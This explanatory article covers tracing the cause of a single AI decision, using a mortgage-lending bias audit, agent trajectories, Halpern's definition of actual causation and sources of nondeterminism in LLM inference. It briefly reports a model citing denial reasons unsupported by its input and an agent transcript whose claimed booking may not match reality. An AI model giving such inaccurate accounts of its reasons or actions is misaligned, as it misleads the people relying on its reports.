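# Traceability of AI decisions: reconstructing the causal chain behind a model's output

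## What there is to trace between a prompt and a decision

Tracing an AI decision means establishing what caused it, step by step. A decision here is a single output or action of an AI system, such as refusing a loan or deleting a file. Its causal chain is the series of causes that led to it from the input, the system's training and chance. Tracing requires more than a general explanation, which describes how a model tends to behave over many inputs. A bank may know that its model refuses most applicants with heavy debts and still be unable to tell one of them what caused their refusal.

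These systems are mostly large language models, programs that extend a text one small piece at a time, and increasingly agents, which are language models connected to tools. A single loan decision illustrates most of what an investigator would have to follow.

### One application, from text to refusal

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small open models thousands of mortgage applications from US lending records. They told each model to act as an underwriting assistant, listed nine numbered reasons for denial that US lenders use, and gave it eight facts per application. Six were about the application itself: the type, purpose and size of the loan, the applicant's income, and the ratios of debts to income and of the loan to the property's value. The other two were the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of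 its population. The model had to give its decision on one line and the numbers of its reasons on the next. Suppose an applicant with debts at 45% of income gets a denial citing reasons 1 (debt-to-income ratio) and 4 (collateral).

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and looks up a list of numbers for every token. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe step by step. At each position in the text the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice:

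new list = old list + attention's addition + multilayer perceptron's addition

Attention carries information from one position to another. An attention block has several heads working in parallel, each of which computes a set of weights over the current position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what those positions hold, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream. This is how a debt ratio in the middle of the prompt can affect the computation at its end. The multilayer perceptron, or feedforward network, treats every position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by one learned matrix, puts each result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a list of the original length, which is added to the stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 paper, concludes that the residual stream is therefore the only channel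 between components in different layers and positions, which means the 45% can affect the answer only through numbers in that stream.

A forward pass is one full run of the network's computation, from the text so far to probabilities for the next token. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes during a forward pass. A component is any part of the network that researchers can study separately, such as a neuron or an attention head.

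Those probabilities come from the list at the last position. A final matrix turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. If "Deny" scores 0.4 higher than "Approve" and everything else is negligible, "Deny" gets about 60% and "Approve" about 40%. Because components only add to the stream, the score for "Deny" is, apart from a rescaling step, a sum with one term for each head, one for each perceptron, and one for the last token's starting list. Each term covers only a direct contribution. An early head also changes what every later layer receives, and that influence is included in the later layers' terms.

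Software then picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A draw works as if the probabilities were laid end to end from 0 to 1, with "Deny" covering, for example, the stretch up to 0.6 and "Approve" the rest. A random number of 0.55 would then produce a refusal and 0.75 an approval, from the same application and the same forward pass. Agarwal and colleagues always took the most probable token, which removes the draw as a cause, but a deployed system may still not repeat its output exactly.

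The model adds each chosen token to the text before the next forward pass begins. It has already written "Deny" by the time it produces the numbers 1 and 4, so in this format the written reasons cannot have caused the decision. They may still reflect the computation that did, but the audit gives reason to doubt it. One of the four models, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, often cited credit history although the prompt contained no credit information. Among applications from majority-Black neighbourhoods in Georgia that it denied both with the original neighbourhood figures and with those of a majority-White neighbourhood, it cited credit history for 52.6% with the original figures and 45.9% with the substituted ones.

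### When the model has tools

A working loan system would probably do more than answer one prompt. It might fetch the lender's current policy from a document store (retrieval), query a credit bureau, run an affordability calculator and call the model again to check the draft. A surrounding program, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness, passes the model's requests to the tools and puts the results back into the text. The model and harness together make up the agent.

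The ordered steps of such a run form a trajectory. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, treats it as a sequence ending in a decision, where each step is a model call, a tool call, a retrieval, a read or write of stored memory, or a branch. At every step, the system randomly draws an action from a distribution that depends on all earlier actions. A run with twenty model calls can contain several thousand forward passes.

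Errors in earlier steps carry over into later ones. If the retrieval step returns last year's policy, with a debt ceiling of 43%, when this year's ceiling is 50%, an applicant at 45% will be refused even if every later step works correctly. An investigator who looks only at the final model call would find that the model correctly applied the rule it was given.

Developers also use "trajectory", "trace" and "transcript" for the stored log of a run. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, for instance, defines a trace as the end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. The log can differ from what happened. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, anyone tracing a loan decision has to settle at the start whether they are explaining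 a sentence the model produced or an entry in the lender's system.

### Finding a cause by changing something

A log records the order of events, but order alone does not establish cause. The usual test is to intervene by setting one part of a system to a chosen value, leaving the rest alone, and observing what changes downstream. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) open *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* with the example of a weather station's altitude and the temperature it measures. The two vary together, so each predicts the other. But moving the station up a mountain lowers the reading, while putting a heater beside the thermometer does not change the station's altitude. Altitude therefore affects temperature, but not the other way round. Mooij and colleagues write do(X = x) for forcing X to take the value x. X causes Y if the distribution of Y under do(X = x)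 differs from its distribution under do(X = x′) for at least one pair of values x and x′.

Setting a variable to a value is different from picking out the cases that already have that value. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. Crime is lower when sales are low, but closing every ice cream shop would leave crime unchanged. A lender that compares refused with accepted applicants in its files is picking out cases, so the differences it finds may not have caused the refusals.

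Agarwal and colleagues intervened by submitting each of 8,373 applications twice, once as filed and once with the neighbourhood figures of a majority-White area in the same metropolitan region, matched for income to within 10%. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications from majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York as filed and 34.0% after the swap. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the swap produced the difference. When an application flipped from denial to approval, the pair also shows that the model would have approved that application with the other figures. It doesn't show which of the two figures mattered, since neighbourhood income could also shift slightly, or how that figure acted inside the network. It is harder to determine whether a factor that passes such a test is the actual cause of a particular decision.

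Researchers can run the same kind of test inside the network, but they have no such access to a human loan officer's thinking. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a 2026 paper, writes a small network as a chain of equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, the H's are activations and Y is the output. An intervention can set one neuron to zero or replace an activation with its value from another run. The chain has no randomness of its own, so the input and the intervention together determine the output.

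For the loan agent, causes may lie in five places, each with its own kind of intervention.

| Place | A possible cause of the refusal | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The debt ratio, a neighbourhood figure, or an instruction the applicant never sees | Edit it and run the model again |
| Internal computation | An attention head that carries the debt ratio to the last position | Replace the head's activation with its value from another application |
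| Random draws | The number that fell in the "Deny" stretch | Keep the probabilities and draw again |
| Earlier steps | Retrieval of an outdated policy | Put in the current policy and continue from there |
| Training | Texts that associate certain neighbourhoods with unpaid debts | Train again without them |

The places are not independent of one another. When Agarwal and colleagues added an instruction to disregard the neighbourhood, the average gap in denial rates fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 4.1 to 4.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. The same instruction had opposite effects because the models have different weights, the numbers fixed in training. The markers that separate the instruction from the application are also part of the input. The researchers used one chat format for all four models, which was not the format the models were trained on, and they caution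 that this may have changed how strongly the instruction worked.

Training takes the most compute to test directly, because the model has to be built again. Comparing related models takes less compute but is only a rough substitute. Llama-Open-Finance-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on financial material. It cited insufficient cash significantly more often for the minority-neighbourhood version in 8 of 15 combinations of state and ethnic group, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in none. This makes the extra training a possible cause but doesn't identify which text in it was responsible.

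### Two meanings of "traceability"

In policy documents, "traceability" usually means a record of which data, model version and settings were involved. Under the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, datasets, processes and decisions should be traceable so that others can analyse a system's outputs. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, published in 2026, grades such records from T0 (no record) to T4 (a record outsiders can verify independently). Full logs with the model's name, the dates and the relevant settings reach T3. Even with T4 records, a lender could still not know why it refused a particular applicant.

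Other sources use "traceability" to mean an account of what caused the output. IBM's *What is explainable AI?* (2023) gives the example of DeepLIFT, a technique that compares each neuron's activation with a reference value and draws links between the active neurons. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, argues that traceability should cover how a system worked, how and for what purpose people built it, and why it behaves as it does.

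A complete record of a decision can still leave its cause unknown. Suppose the lender kept everything: prompt, model version, settings, random numbers and answer. The file would prove that the 45% was in the prompt, but not that it affected the decision, and the refusal might stand if the figure were 35%. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, a 2026 review, describes the same gap in automated research, where a log can show that one task used another's output without showing why the workflow took that path. Guidelines from the European project PANELFIT seem to overlook this gap when they say that documenting the data, processes and algorithms behind a decision enables people to identify why it was erroneous.

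A language model computes probabilities with fixed arithmetic, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Chance enters mainly when software draws a token from those probabilities, and the software can log the random number it uses. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, maintains that outputs of language models "defy step by step tracing" because they are probabilistic, but the quantity of arithmetic and the lack of labels on it are harder obstacles.

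Traceability here means tracing causes, and records serve as evidence. Mahale describes an effect as a contrast with something that happened, so the record limits which effects anyone can estimate afterwards, whatever the law requires a lender to keep. Testing the effect of one figure in a prompt requires the exact prompt, so that only that figure changes, and the original random numbers, so that the effect of the edit can be separated from chance. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 assessment catalogue, goes further than most. Under it, developers should store the intermediate values the model computed, or justify leaving them out, where results are not deterministic and traceability requires it. Records also have more ordinary weaknesses. *Record Sufficiency*, a 2026 paper on what decision records must preserve, cites research in which some respondents described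 colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them.

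## Why the cause of one decision is harder to state than a model's general behaviour

To trace the refusal of the applicant whose debts were 45% of income, a lender needs an account of this particular refusal rather than refusals like it. The account can include only causes that operated in this case. If the agent never opened the applicant's credit file, nothing in the file caused the refusal, however much credit files matter in other cases. Each link in the account must also produce the next, with no gaps between the figure in the prompt and the word "Deny". Finally, the account must be complete at a stated level of detail, since nobody can tell when it is finished if the level isn't stated. An account of the agent's steps must include every step that made a difference, and an account of attention heads must include every head that did.

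An actual cause is something that brought about one particular event. Joseph Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) illustrates the idea with smoking. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. The claim that thirty years of heavy smoking gave David cancer last year is about one man, and it could be false even though the general claim is true.

### Why neither account yields the other

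*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Bad credit does lead to refusals at this bank, but only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. Someone reasoning from the general pattern would wrongly blame her credit score, which the bank never checked. According to Urbaniak and colleagues, SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among its inputs, tends to split the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit.

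A trace of Alice's refusal would be just as poor a guide to how the bank decides in general. It would follow only the branch for women and would not show how the bank treats men with good credit. A general explanation has to cover the branches that did not run in her case, which an account of her one decision has to leave out.

Rates don't show what caused an individual decision either. The neighbourhood swap in the mortgage audit lowered Llama-3.1-8B's denial rate for one group from 54.7% to 34.0%. Some applications may have gone from denial to approval and others from approval to denial, and the rates give only the net change of 20.7 percentage points. The swap therefore reversed at least 20.7 of the 54.7 points of denials, or about 38% of them, and possibly all of them. The researchers could look up each pair of runs to see which decisions changed, but a lender that kept only the rates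 could not tell a denied applicant whether the swap had reversed their decision.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026), in *From Type to Token*, write the effect on one individual q as

τ_q = Y_q(1) − Y_q(0),

which is q's outcome with the factor minus q's outcome without it. Population studies estimate averages of this quantity, and an average can hide it completely. If a factor turns a tenth of all applications from approval to refusal and another tenth from refusal to approval, its average effect is zero, yet it was decisive for a fifth of the applicants. Delbianco and colleagues conclude that population data can be evidence for an individual effect without being part of it. For people, nobody can observe both terms, because a patient either takes a drug or doesn't. A model can process the same application twice, which makes the individual effect measurable as long as everything else stays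 the same between the runs.

### Some of the causal history, or all of it

People usually settle for much less than a full causal chain, and one influential theory of explanation supports this. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car. These have their own causes, going back to the driver's upbringing and the building of the road. The chains branch and merge, and between any two links there are further links. Lewis calls the strongest true statement about this history the "whole explanation", but thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey it. He considers every piece of explanatory information worth having, even though nobody will find all of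 it.

By this standard, a lender explains a refusal if it truthfully names the debt ratio as one of the causes. Negative information also counts, such as the fact that no loan officer had handled the file. So does general information, which in Lewis's view describes what the histories of many similar events have in common, such as the friction, heat and released oxygen behind every match that lights. All of this can be true and useful even when most of the causal chain is unknown.

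Asking for the complete causal history of a car crash would be hopeless. It is less hopeless for a computer, where one of Lewis's obstacles doesn't apply. A forward pass consists of a finite number of separate arithmetic steps, and software can store every intermediate result. But the history that runs back through the training texts and the people who wrote them has no natural end. It therefore makes sense to ask for a whole causal chain only between stated endpoints, such as the prompt and the answer of a model with fixed weights.

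A complete record of a model's computation is not a causal history in Lewis's sense, because a causal history includes the relations of dependence between events, and a recording contains only the events. In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) give the example of AlphaGo, the neural network that beat human champions at the board game Go. Its operators can record all its parameters and every state it passes through, but it is still hard to find out why it chose a particular move.

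Albantakis and colleagues also use AlphaGo to separate the two kinds of question. The first is whether AlphaGo typically invades when its opponent builds a *moyo*, a loose framework for claiming territory. A large sample of games could answer that. The second is which part of the pattern on the board caused a particular move, and answering it requires a criterion for when something counts as a cause on a single occasion.

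### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Halpern's criterion starts from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine their values. Formally, a model M contains:

- exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- endogenous variables, whose values the model computes;
- a range of possible values for each variable;
- an equation for each endogenous variable, which gives its value from the values of the others.

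No variable may influence itself through a loop. A context u assigns a value to every exogenous variable, and the equations then determine the values of all other variables. An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the equation for X with the constant x.

A language model fits this form well, since its arithmetic is already a chain of equations. The context can contain the prompt, the weights and the random numbers, and the endogenous variables can be activations and output tokens. There is no loop, because a generated token affects only later forward passes. To ask about the debt ratio, an investigator makes it a separate endogenous variable whose value comes from the context.

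Now let X be one or more endogenous variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome, for instance "the model refused". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables with actual values w, such that φ fails when X is set to x′ and W stays at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
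- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, as Halpern notes, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. AC2 is the main condition. When W is empty, it is the "but-for" test familiar from law, which X passes if the outcome would not have occurred without it. A non-empty W lets the investigator keep some facts as they were while changing X.

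Halpern introduced the restriction of W to actual values in 2015. He and Judea Pearl had published the original definition in 2001 and an update in 2005, and both allowed tests in which other variables took values they never had. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading counts as a cause of the death, because the definition allows a test in which B shoots and C does not. The 2005 update corrected this case with an extra condition. The 2015 version gets the same result more simply, by ruling out tests that make B shoot, and so keeps to causes that operated on the occasion.

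### A refusal with two sufficient grounds

Suppose a lender refuses a loan if the applicant's debt ratio is above 0.4 or if the applicant has missed two payments. One applicant has a ratio of 0.45 and two missed payments. The lender's rule can be written as R = max(D, P), where D = 1 for a high ratio, P = 1 for the missed payments and R = 1 for a refusal.

| Change | D | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
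| None | 1 | 1 | Refusal |
| Lower the debt ratio | 0 | 1 | Refusal |
| Remove the missed payments | 1 | 0 | Refusal |
| Do both | 0 | 0 | Approval |

Changing D alone leaves the refusal in place, even with P held at its actual value of 1, and the same is true of changing P alone with D held fixed. Neither variable therefore satisfies AC2 by itself. The pair satisfies AC2 because changing both removes the refusal, and it satisfies AC3 because neither variable is sufficient alone. The actual cause is the high debt ratio and the missed payments together, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

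This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough by themselves to produce the outcome. It also occurs inside neural networks. The but-for test, applied to one factor at a time, would find that nothing caused the refusal. The two earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions would count D and P each as a cause, both under this rule and under one that refuses only applicants who have both problems. The 2015 definition distinguishes the two rules, because it counts each problem as a cause by itself only under the second, where removing either one gets the loan approved. The difference matters to the applicant, who after paying down the debts would still be refused under the first rule but approved under the second.

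Halpern gives a similar example with quantities. Company A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If 120 kg is enough to kill them, each company's dumping is a cause, since either amount alone would fall short. If 80 kg is enough, only A's is, because the fish would have died whatever B did. If 50 kg is enough, only the two together are the cause. Contributions to a language model's scores add up in a comparable way. The size of a component's contribution to the score for "Deny" doesn't establish whether that component was an actual cause, because that also depends on the other contributions and on the score that "Deny" had to beat.

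### Two stones and one bottle

In the loan case, the two grounds have an equal claim to be the cause. The possible causes are unequal in a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Most people would still say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not.

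If the model contains only the two throws and the shattering, it has the same form as the loan rule and cannot tell Suzy from Billy. Halpern adds a variable for each hit:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit
- Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

In the actual context, Suzy and Billy both throw, but only Suzy hits the bottle. To test Suzy's throw, we set it to 0 and hold "Billy hits" at its actual value, 0. Nobody hits the bottle and it stays whole, so AC2 holds and her throw is an actual cause. To test Billy's throw, we set it to 0. Suzy still hits, and the bottle breaks whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

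Philosophers call this preemption, because one potential cause prevents another from operating. Alice's refusal has the same structure. Her bank's equations can be written as:

- Check = the applicant is a man
- Check failed = check and bad credit
- Loan = the applicant is a man and the check did not fail

If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her anyway, so the simple but-for test does not count her gender as a cause. It does not count her credit as a cause either. But Alice did not actually fail a check, so we can hold "check failed" at its actual value of 0 and change her gender, and she then gets the loan. Changing her credit makes no difference, whichever variables are held at their actual values. Her gender is therefore the actual cause, as intuition suggests.

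The test relies on an odd situation, in which a man with bad credit passes a check that his bank carries out. Halpern discusses a case where relying on an odd situation gives the wrong answer. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If the poison is held in place, removing the antidote would be fatal, so the test counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Halpern proposes discarding test situations that are less normal than what actually happened. The equations don't define what is normal, so the investigator has to judge that. The same problem arises when a researcher holds one activation fixed and changes others, since the network might never produce that combination by itself.

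### Computing the causes of a prediction

With five variables, an investigator can check AC2 and AC3 by hand, but the general problem is hard. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. For sets of variables, minimality requires a further search to show that no smaller set would do. The 2015 definition is still easier to compute than its predecessors.

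*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, August 2026) presents a method that finds all the minimal actual causes of a neural network's prediction. The user supplies a structural causal model of the input features, each of which must be true or false. The network stays fixed and turns the features into a score.

Their running example is a network that scores loan applicants for risk of default and classes them as high risk at 0.5 or above. One applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, no unsecured exposure (lending without adequate backing) and no guarantor. The score is 0.66. Changing high expenses to low reduces it to 0.41, so high expenses are an actual cause. Changing only the cash flow leaves the score high, because the example's equations then introduce unsecured exposure. If unsecured exposure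 is also held at its actual value, the score falls below 0.5, so negative cash flow is a second actual cause.

A direct search would try every candidate cause with every choice of W. Each variable can be part of the candidate, stay at its actual value or follow its equation, so n variables give up to 3ⁿ combinations. Strobel and colleagues examine many combinations at once:

1. They take candidate causes in order of size and skip any that contains a cause already found, which guarantees minimality.
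2. For each candidate, they leave the role of every other variable undecided and compute an interval that is certain to contain all the resulting scores.
3. If the whole interval lies in the high-risk range, no choice of W can work and they drop the candidate. If the whole interval lies outside it, the candidate is a cause.
4. If the interval straddles the boundary, they decide the role of one more variable, which splits the problem in two, and repeat.

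They tested the method on artificial causal models and trained networks, with nine runs at each size, each limited to 180 seconds. It completed every run with up to 28 variables, where the worst-case search covers about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations, in a median of 34.5 seconds. At 30 variables a third of the runs failed to finish, and at 34 none finished. Brute force completed every run at 20 variables and none at 22.

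Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, and almost 30% had at least 15. Another 18.3% had none, because no permitted change moved the output far enough. An explanation that names a single factor will often leave out others that are equally valid causes.

The researchers also applied the method to a realistic task. They trained a network on US government data to flag households receiving food assistance whose benefit decisions might contain errors, and took the equations linking 20 features from the federal eligibility rules. The flagged households had 11 distinct profiles. The method found a median of 23 minimal causes per profile, in a median of 4.6 seconds. When the researchers ignored the links between features, the median rose to 50 causes, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious under the eligibility rules. The network was right only 62.8% of the time, barely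 better than the 60.3% from always giving the more common answer. This low accuracy doesn't invalidate the causes, because they explain why the network flagged a household, whether or not the flag was correct.

With ten variables, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden units had little effect on the running time, because the search depends on the number of variables in the causal model. But this also means that the method treats the whole network as a single link. It finds which input features caused the prediction, without showing the steps in between. To trace those steps, an investigator would have to make the network's components into variables too, and with 1,000 variables, 3ⁿ has 478 digits. Finding the links one at a time and joining them would not be reliable either, since under Halpern's definition A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C.

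Approximate methods can handle more variables. Urbaniak and colleagues use random sampling instead of searching for a suitable W, and score each candidate cause by how often changing it matters across the samples. In their tests, exact enumeration exceeded the 60-minute limit at 17 variables. Sampling continued to between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the test, and still identified 85% of causes correctly at 89 variables. However, it may miss a dependence that only a rare choice of W reveals. The score also measures how much responsibility a candidate bears rather than whether it was a cause, and it depends on how the analyst weights the possible choices of W.

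Albantakis and colleagues instead compare what happened with all alternative states of a system, giving each the same weight. This measures the strength of every causal link from one time step to the next, even in systems with randomness. But it requires knowing how the system would behave in every possible state, and a system of 20 on-off elements already has about a million. Neither approach works for anything near the number of activations in a large language model.

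### What the definition leaves open

Halpern's definition of a cause is relative to a model, and it leaves the choice of variables open. Consider two programs for the loan rule above. One computes both conditions and refuses if either is true. The other checks the debt ratio first, and checks missed payments only if the ratio is acceptable. For an applicant who fails on both grounds, the pair is the cause in the first program. In the second, if the model has a variable for each check, it has the same structure as the stone-throwing case, and the debt ratio alone is the cause because the program never checked missed payments. The two programs give the same answer to every possible application, so an investigator can't tell them apart by editing applications and comparing answers, and has to look inside the program.

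Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, had already treated this dependence on the choice of variables as useful. He took examples in which the 2005 definition of causation seemed to give the wrong verdict, and showed that each description fits two stories about which people have different intuitions. Adding variables to the causal model distinguishes the stories, and the verdicts then match the intuitions. When a program has readable code, an investigator can usually tell which variables reflect how it works. The parts of a neural network are not labelled, and the variables could be neurons, attention heads or learned features.

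The outcome φ also needs a definition, because AC2 tests whether φ would have failed, and that depends on what counts as failing. For the applicant with a score of 0.66, high expenses caused the classification as high risk rather than low risk, because the alternative score of 0.41 is below 0.5. In their artificial tests, Strobel and colleagues counted the outcome as changed only if the score moved by more than 0.3. By that criterion, high expenses would not be a cause, because the two scores differ by only 0.25. Generated text allows even more ways to define the outcome. If φ is "the model refused", few words in the prompt may matter, but if φ is the exact wording of a long refusal letter, almost any edit could change it, and nearly everything in the prompt becomes a cause.

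Lewis handles this with contrastive questions, which are questions about why one thing happened rather than another. He visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University had invited him. His liking for good philosophy and nice scenery also helped cause the trip, but it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne, because it would equally have helped cause a visit to the other places. Likewise, a loan applicant who asks "why was I refused, and not approved?" wants a factor that separates those two outcomes. "Why was I refused, and not referred to a loan officer?" is a different question about the same decision, and it may have a different answer.

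In Lewis's view, a chance event has a causal history that can explain it, but nothing explains why a chance process gave one result rather than the other. An applicant can still be told why software that draws its decision at random refused rather than approved, because the software uses a definite random number. If a draw of 0.55 gives a refusal and 0.75 would have given an approval, the draw is an ordinary variable in the causal model and an actual cause of the refusal. This answer is correct, though the applicant may find it a poor reason.

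Even after the variables and the contrast are settled, someone must decide which of the actual causes to report. Lewis observes that people who argue over "the cause" of a crash often agree about its history and differ only on which part is most remarkable, most blameworthy or easiest to remedy. In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) summarise psychological research finding that people tend to pick abnormal events over normal ones and actions over omissions, and that they judge an agent more harshly for harm it could foresee. A regulator, an engineer and an applicant could therefore read the same list of 23 causes and each pick a different one.

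Finally, the definition assumes that the context stays the same in every test. A test on a language model therefore needs the original weights, the original random numbers, and arithmetic that gives the same results each time.

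## Running the same decision again exactly

A causal test on a past refusal is unreliable if rerunning the same prompt doesn't always reproduce the refusal. Suppose a lender lowers the applicant's debt ratio in the prompt, runs the model again and gets an approval. If the unedited prompt also gives an approval one time in twenty, the new approval may not be due to the lower debt ratio. Mahale therefore proposes replaying runs without edits, measuring how often their outcomes change, and reporting no effect smaller than that rate. Exact replay, which reruns a recorded decision with every intermediate value and random draw the same as before, would reduce this rate to zero.

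### What the lender has to keep

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, including the numerical precision they ran at | A later version of the model may decide differently |
| Full input, including hidden instructions and formatting markers | The rerun differs from the original in more than the edit |
| Sampling settings | The same random draw can pick another token |
| Random draws, or the seed that generated them | The effect of an edit gets mixed up with chance |
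| Result of every tool call, and when it ran | A new credit report may show debts the old one didn't |
| Software and hardware versions | Nobody can tell a rounding difference from a real effect |

According to Mahale, most monitoring tools already record enough to put an agent's steps in order. Rerunning one step with a changed action, while keeping the original randomness everywhere else, requires more than that record. Each random draw should come from a key that depends only on the run, the step and the repetition, not on the text so far or the number of earlier draws. Developers can build this in from the start without overhead, but they cannot add it to old runs. They also need to label which of the agent's tools have effects that cannot be undone, because a replay can call an affordability calculator again but must not send a second refusal letter.

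### How a recorded draw fixes a token

If three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are laid end to end from 0 to 1, the second covers 0.5 to 0.8, so a recorded draw of 0.62 picks it in every replay with the same probabilities. Small errors in the probabilities usually don't change the choice. If the first token's probability rose to 0.501, a draw of 0.62 would still pick the second token, but a draw of 0.5005 would pick the first instead of the second.

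Many serving programs get the same odds in another way. They add random noise, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, to each token's score and take the token with the highest total. A seed, the number from which software generates its random numbers, determines the noise. The seed must be tied to the request. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoRun* that a request can move to another slot on the server when other requests finish, and must still receive the same random numbers after the move.

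At temperature zero, sampling is no longer random and the most probable token is always chosen. Neither temperature zero nor a fixed seed at another temperature guarantees the same text every time, because both settings control only how a token is chosen from the probabilities, and the probabilities can change between runs.

### Why the probabilities change

Computers store most numbers in a neural network with a limited count of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in 2025, gives an extreme case:

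(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, the computer rounds away the 0.1 because it doesn't keep enough digits to store it alongside 10²⁰. A forward pass contains a huge number of sums, and their order can depend on how busy the server is.

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch because this makes better use of the chip. A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, divides the work differently for small and large batches. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a request that needs the sum of a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy, and gets (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, each processor can handle whole requests, adding a, b, c and d in sequence. The two results can differ in their last digits.

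The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, gave identical bits every time. He showed that variation in a model's forward pass does not come from the chip's parallel processors finishing in a different order each time, which many engineers had blamed. Given exactly the same batch, the server produces exactly the same output. An individual user cannot control the batch, though, because it depends on who else is using the service. Under Halpern's definition, the load on the server is part of the context, and it can be an actual cause of the refusal when two tokens are nearly tied.

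To measure this effect, Horace He asked the open model Qwen3-235B for 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, each 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

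One changed token can change the rest of a text, because the model uses the tokens it has already written to choose the next one. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most hardly matched after the first difference. The problem is especially pronounced in models that reason at length before answering, where rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

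When a model's wording changes between runs, its decision sometimes changes too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%). A lender whose model wrote a few hundred words of reasoning before each decision might see something similar, though the rate would depend on how many applicants were close to the approval threshold.

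### The price of repeatable arithmetic

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B),

where x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model's code and weights, D the deployment (serving software, chips and how the work is divided among them), T a set of kernel choices fixed in advance, and B everything about the batch. A system is batch-invariant if y stays the same whatever B is. The lender can then leave B out of its records, which is just as well, since B includes other customers' requests.

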